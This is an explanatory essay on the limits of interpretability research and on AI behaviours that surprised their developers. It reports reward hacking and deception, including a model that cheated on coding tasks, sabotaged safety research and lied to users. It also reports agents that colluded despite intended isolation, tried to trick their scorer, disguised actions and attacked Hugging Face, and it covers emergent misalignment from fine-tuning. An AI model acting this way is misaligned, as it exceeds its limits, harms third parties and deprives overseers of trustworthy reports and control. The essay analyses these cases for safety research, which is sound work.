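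Hendrycks and Hiscott's best evidence is the track record of interpretability research. Researchers once used *saliency maps* to highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on, but a 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when some of the network's layers were replaced with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly. *Sparse autoencoders*, which separate a network's activity into features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh on the science, since they leave out induction heads and clock arithmetic, but neither discovery has yet helped a developer forecast what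 a leading model will do.

### A chip studied like a brain

Studying a network's parts can also mislead researchers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. They could check whether the results were right because engineers understand the chip completely.

The chip ran three old video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time in a simulation and found some that stopped only one of the games when disabled. Each transistor does a tiny job, such as part of an addition, that one game relies on and another doesn't. A neuroscientist who found something similar in a brain might wrongly conclude that the part was dedicated to a single behavior.

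In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls Yuri Lazebnik's joke about how a biologist would study a radio. The biologist removes a transistor from each of a hundred radios and notes that they now buzz, while an engineer traces the wiring and draws a diagram.

If switching off an attention head removes an ability, that alone doesn't show what the head does, just as disabling a transistor doesn't show what the transistor does. The evidence for induction heads is stronger because researchers have something closer to an engineer's circuit diagram. They can describe what information the first head passes to the second, and they used that knowledge to give one-layer networks an ability that such networks normally lack.

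### Many explanations for one network

A diagram that fits a network perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on exclusive-or, the rule that a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. You can apply this rule in two ways that always give the same answer. One is to check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. The other is to check whether only the bottom switch is up or only the top one is.

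In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, researchers found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

The researchers also tried the opposite approach, starting with two possible algorithms. To test whether the network used either one, they changed its internal values and checked whether its answer changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

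This problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Exclusive-or is an unusually weak test, though, because two switches have only four combinations, and an explanation could easily match all four answers but be wrong about how the network works. A harder task should rule out more explanations, and in the team's own experiments, networks that had to learn several rules at once did have fewer, at least up to four rules. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

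They also suggest that having several explanations may not matter if all of them make good predictions. That works for the staircase light, where every explanation gives the same four answers. It is less reassuring for a language model, because two explanations can agree on every prompt researchers have tried and disagree on a new one, and developers need to forecast how the model will respond to new prompts.

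This kind of revision has already happened with small networks that learned *group operations*, a family of problems that includes clock arithmetic. According to Barez and colleagues, one team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023, and a second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete.

### The pragmatic turn

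Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the clock arithmetic network, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Later that year the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and would work on specific safety problems, measuring its progress on tasks that researchers can test today. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only if those fail.

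Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers there found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that was linked to recognising tests. They suppressed it and observed the model's behaviour. This gave them a better estimate of how the model would behave when it doesn't recognise a test, though it did not explain how the model recognises tests. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the intervention, which might also change other things about the model.

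Researchers who take the pragmatic approach accept much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers find and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons, and Anthropic did something very similar with Claude. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to also keep looking for a complete explanation.

Some researchers think the ambitious programme is necessary. Leo Gao argues, in Barez and colleagues' summary, that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended the programme by arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. That is a good reason to fund some research without an obvious use, but it doesn't show that this programme will succeed, because people could have said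 the same about many theories that led nowhere.

### Is it greedy?

An explanation is greedy in Dennett's sense if it skips levels between the parts and the whole and gets something wrong as a result. Mechanistic interpretability is mostly not greedy in this sense, because heads, features and circuits are levels between the parameters and the behaviour. The explanation of copying, for example, doesn't mention any parameters. Looking for circuits is more like looking for storms than tracking molecules, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with weather and molecules would be fair only if researchers tried to predict a model's behaviour from its parameters one by one.

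An intermediate level can still be the wrong one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call on the field to examine its own concepts. "Feature" and "circuit" need that examination because nobody has settled what makes something a real part of a network rather than a convenient label. One practical test is whether knowing about the rest of the network still improves your predictions once you know the circuit. The five frequencies did well on this test, since the clock network worked better with everything else removed. The Chinchilla circuit did badly because a small change of format made other parts of the model matter.

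Researchers become greedy reductionists when they search a model for a circuit that produces deception, find none, and conclude that the model won't deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues warn against this because current methods examine only part of what a model computes. Many of these methods also study a simplified stand-in for the model, which may produce the same answers in a different way. Even a complete search for one known circuit would not rule out deception. One network can follow the rule for a staircase light in 85 ways, and a model may likewise have more than one way to deceive.

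## Which model behaviours surprised their developers, and how do developers prepare for more?

Some of the biggest surprises in language models were behaviours that nobody was measuring, so forecasts of test scores did not cover them. Researchers have examined two of these cases closely enough for us to ask whether anyone could have predicted them.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

The first case began with a coding experiment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full, and an early version of the paper appeared in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it.

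The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, and did so on more than 80% of new coding requests. But it also started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless requests. The team named this effect *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* when it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want, and the team uses "emergent" in roughly its language-model sense, not the philosophical one.

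The team measured the effect with eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while weaker models hardly ever did. The team chose the questions and used another model to judge the answers, so these figures don't measure how often a customer would get a harmful reply.

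Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on similar examples with secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Nor, for the most part, did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class.
- Models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests did obey them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

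The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples is doing something underhand to a user who trusts it.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. The team had a model write number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned other models on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. Those models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of a question resembled the training examples. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

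In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, describes a more realistic case than deliberately training a model on secretly insecure code. Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks much as it normally would, except that the model could get full marks on some of them by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then showed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. When researchers used it to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

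### Did anyone expect it?

After the result came out, some people said they had expected it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Emergent Misalignment* that most of them were misremembering what they used to think. A survey that Evans and his colleagues ran before publishing gives some evidence for this, because the researchers they asked had not been told the result and did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a second team, cites the same survey as a sign of an alarming gap in our understanding. Evans called it "a little survey", so it can't show that nobody expected the effect, but he also knows of no earlier theory that predicted it.

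He now thinks, tentatively, that fine-tuning leads the model to infer what kind of assistant would write this code. An assistant that is honest and kind except when writing Python would be very unusual, and the model's training data probably contains no examples of one. The data does contain many characters who are bad in general, so a generally bad assistant is the more probable fit.

Researchers already knew everything this explanation requires, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted the effect. An explanation that works in retrospect, which is all Dennett asks of a crane, may be one of several that would have seemed equally plausible beforehand. A forecaster could have argued that 6,000 coding examples would affect only code, since neural networks can learn very specific habits. Evans's explanation also doesn't yield the figure of 20%.

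A better test of the explanation is whether it helps with new cases. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the examples contained no politics. You would expect this if the model takes on a character who fits the examples, though Evans says the team "played around with things a bit" to make it work.

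This team had already discovered one effect of this kind but still couldn't reliably forecast the next, which surprised them. They had fine-tuned a model to use bird names that were common in the 19th century but have since fallen out of use. When they asked it about recent inventions, it mentioned the electric telegraph. The same training has this effect on some models but not others, and they don't yet know why.

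### Looking inside afterwards

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features linked to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and they could also use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

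Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web pages for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits Evans's explanation well.

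Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute it. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was to its activity on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They argue that a model that had simply turned evil would not show this pattern.

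To check, the researchers told ordinary models to act evil. The average correlation was only −0.08, but individual models differed widely, with one at +0.69 and another at −0.66. The −0.66 was almost the same as that model's correlation after fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't rule out a change of character. Both accounts could be partly right, if fine-tuning strengthens a villainous feature that responds most to questions like the training examples.

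The correlation of −0.73 is also less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and single prompts are harder to predict. When the team added random tokens to the end of a question, its harmfulness score varied by more than 50 points out of 100 depending on the tokens, and distance barely predicted which tokens would raise it. A more detailed measure, fitted to models that were already misaligned, did better.

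It is unclear how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues could undo it with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly quick repairs, but attributes them largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, the team could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

None of this suggests that emergent misalignment was unpredictable in principle, since anyone could have fine-tuned a copy of the model and asked it the eight questions. It is less clear whether researchers could have predicted it without doing so. They could have measured the distances that Li and colleagues used, but they had no reason to until there were misaligned models to explain. Mostly, people hadn't looked, because developers who train a model to write code naturally test its code rather than its answers to unrelated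 questions.

### Twelve hundred agents

The second case involved *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a large test of how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them got impossible tasks by mistake.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from the safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents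 were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. The investigators think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

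Tests of single agents could have revealed part of this. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it tries to cheat, or show one agent a fake message board, full of messages that seem to come from other agents, and see whether it joins in. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the real board soon joined in, so even a small test of this second kind would probably have given a clear warning. But the tester would have had to think of it, and had little reason to while everyone assumed that the agents were isolated.

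Single-agent tests are much worse at revealing which agents will *start* such a board. If one agent in 10,000 would do so, testing 100 agents one at a time gives you a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If you launch 30,000 agents together, there is a 95% chance that at least one will start a board, which the others can then find. A behaviour too rare to show up in tests of individuals can therefore become common in a group.

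Developers can see what a group achieves only by running or simulating one, just as the traffic jam in Nagoya needed about thirty cars to form.

So this case was also predictable in principle, since a trial with more agents and better barriers could have shown much of it safely. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have predicted it from what it already knew. Earlier incidents had occurred during training, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. Someone who knew about those incidents might have expected cheating, but probably not a coordinated attack on this particular company.

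### Should we expect more surprises?

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued that large models would keep surprising people even if their overall progress was smooth. Individual abilities can still jump, they say, just as the weather on one day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

They also describe a second kind of surprise that doesn't require any jump. You can type anything into a language model, so it may have an ability for years before anyone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues found that their own models could work as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did it better, although the team had made almost no effort to teach them this.

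Developers can justify spending a great deal on a larger model because they can predict its loss, but they can't predict exactly which abilities it will have or what harm it might do.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that forecasts should take past surprises into account. Borrowing Anderson's phrase "more is different", he listed four shifts. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and cheap computing made deep networks practical around 2015. Models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt followed in 2020, and grokking in 2021. The gaps between these shifts were getting shorter. If that pattern continues, other trends should break more and more often.

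The argument is clever, but it relies on only four examples, and recent ones are easier to remember, as Steinhardt admitted. He still offered to bet on more shifts. The argument also doesn't predict what the next surprise will be, so a developer who accepts it knows to reserve some time and money but not which test to write.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, disagrees in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He thinks AI will learn to deceive as gradually as children do, and that developers who keep testing their systems will have plenty of time to notice. During a game of hide-and-seek, his five-year-old daughter told his three-year-old son to say she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet, but she whispered so loudly that Ng heard the whole plan. His main evidence is the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that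 all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look sudden.

Ng is partly right. Emergent misalignment did become more common as models improved, rising from almost zero to 20% and then 50%. Current models, like his children, are also often bad at hiding their plans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's cheating model would write in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that it would give the user a more pleasing answer, so anyone reading the reasoning could have predicted the lie.

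But his argument has two gaps. First, you can only watch a behaviour grow if you are measuring it, and nobody was measuring whether insecure code made models praise Nazis. Second, gradual growth can be fast. The agents' message board grew steadily from a single message, but within three days hundreds of agents were attacking another company. They had also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. These disguises were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, which is hardly evidence of a larger plan but is still significant.

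### What developers do about it

By 2026, large developers were using several precautions together, and each suits a different kind of surprise.

The first way to prepare is to set *capability thresholds* in advance. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and decides what safeguards a model will need if it passes. This works even for an ability that appears suddenly, provided someone has thought of it. If safeguards are needed at a score of 50%, and the score jumps from 10% in one model to 80% in the next, the developer gets no early warning but can still add the safeguards before release. A threshold for hacking ability would not have caught emergent misalignment, which changes how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. A developer who tests only single agents may also underestimate what a group can do.

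To test what a model could do without safeguards, companies train internal "helpful-only" versions that answer even dangerous questions. Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company had not intended and did not notice at first. Training them to help with harmful requests had apparently made them behave slightly worse in general.

Developers can also test copies of a model during training. Betley and colleagues tested one open model every ten steps. After about 40 steps, copies trained on insecure code began to favour misaligned answers more than copies trained on secure code did. Regular testing can therefore catch a change while it is still small. But the two groups were already writing different code by then, and the insecure group kept getting better at its task, so stopping early would not have neatly separated the coding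 habit from the misalignment.

All such tests depend on asking the right questions. In one of Evans's experiments, a model learned from thousands of ordinary recipes and a small number of poisonous fish or seafood recipes. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Few developers would think to test for that. Several standard remedies for emergent misalignment also leave a model that does well on general questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original bad examples. Such misbehaviour is even harder to find if the model recognises tests.

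Evans still thinks developers need to test behaviour in as wide a range of situations as possible, because no method of looking inside a model can yet reliably show whether it is aligned. A feature like the toxic persona may reveal a known kind of misalignment even if testers don't ask the question that would bring it out, but it won't necessarily reveal a new kind.

*Staged release* means giving a model to a small group of users before everyone else. Thousands of people will ask things that no tester thought of, so this is a good way to find rare behaviour and unexpected uses before they can affect millions. It won't catch behaviour that appears only at full scale, when many more copies are running and can affect one another. It also wouldn't have helped in July, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

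After release, developers can keep monitoring how people use a model and what it does. This can catch surprises that all other precautions missed, but only after they happen, so it works best for harms that start small and are easy to reverse. After a serious incident, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.
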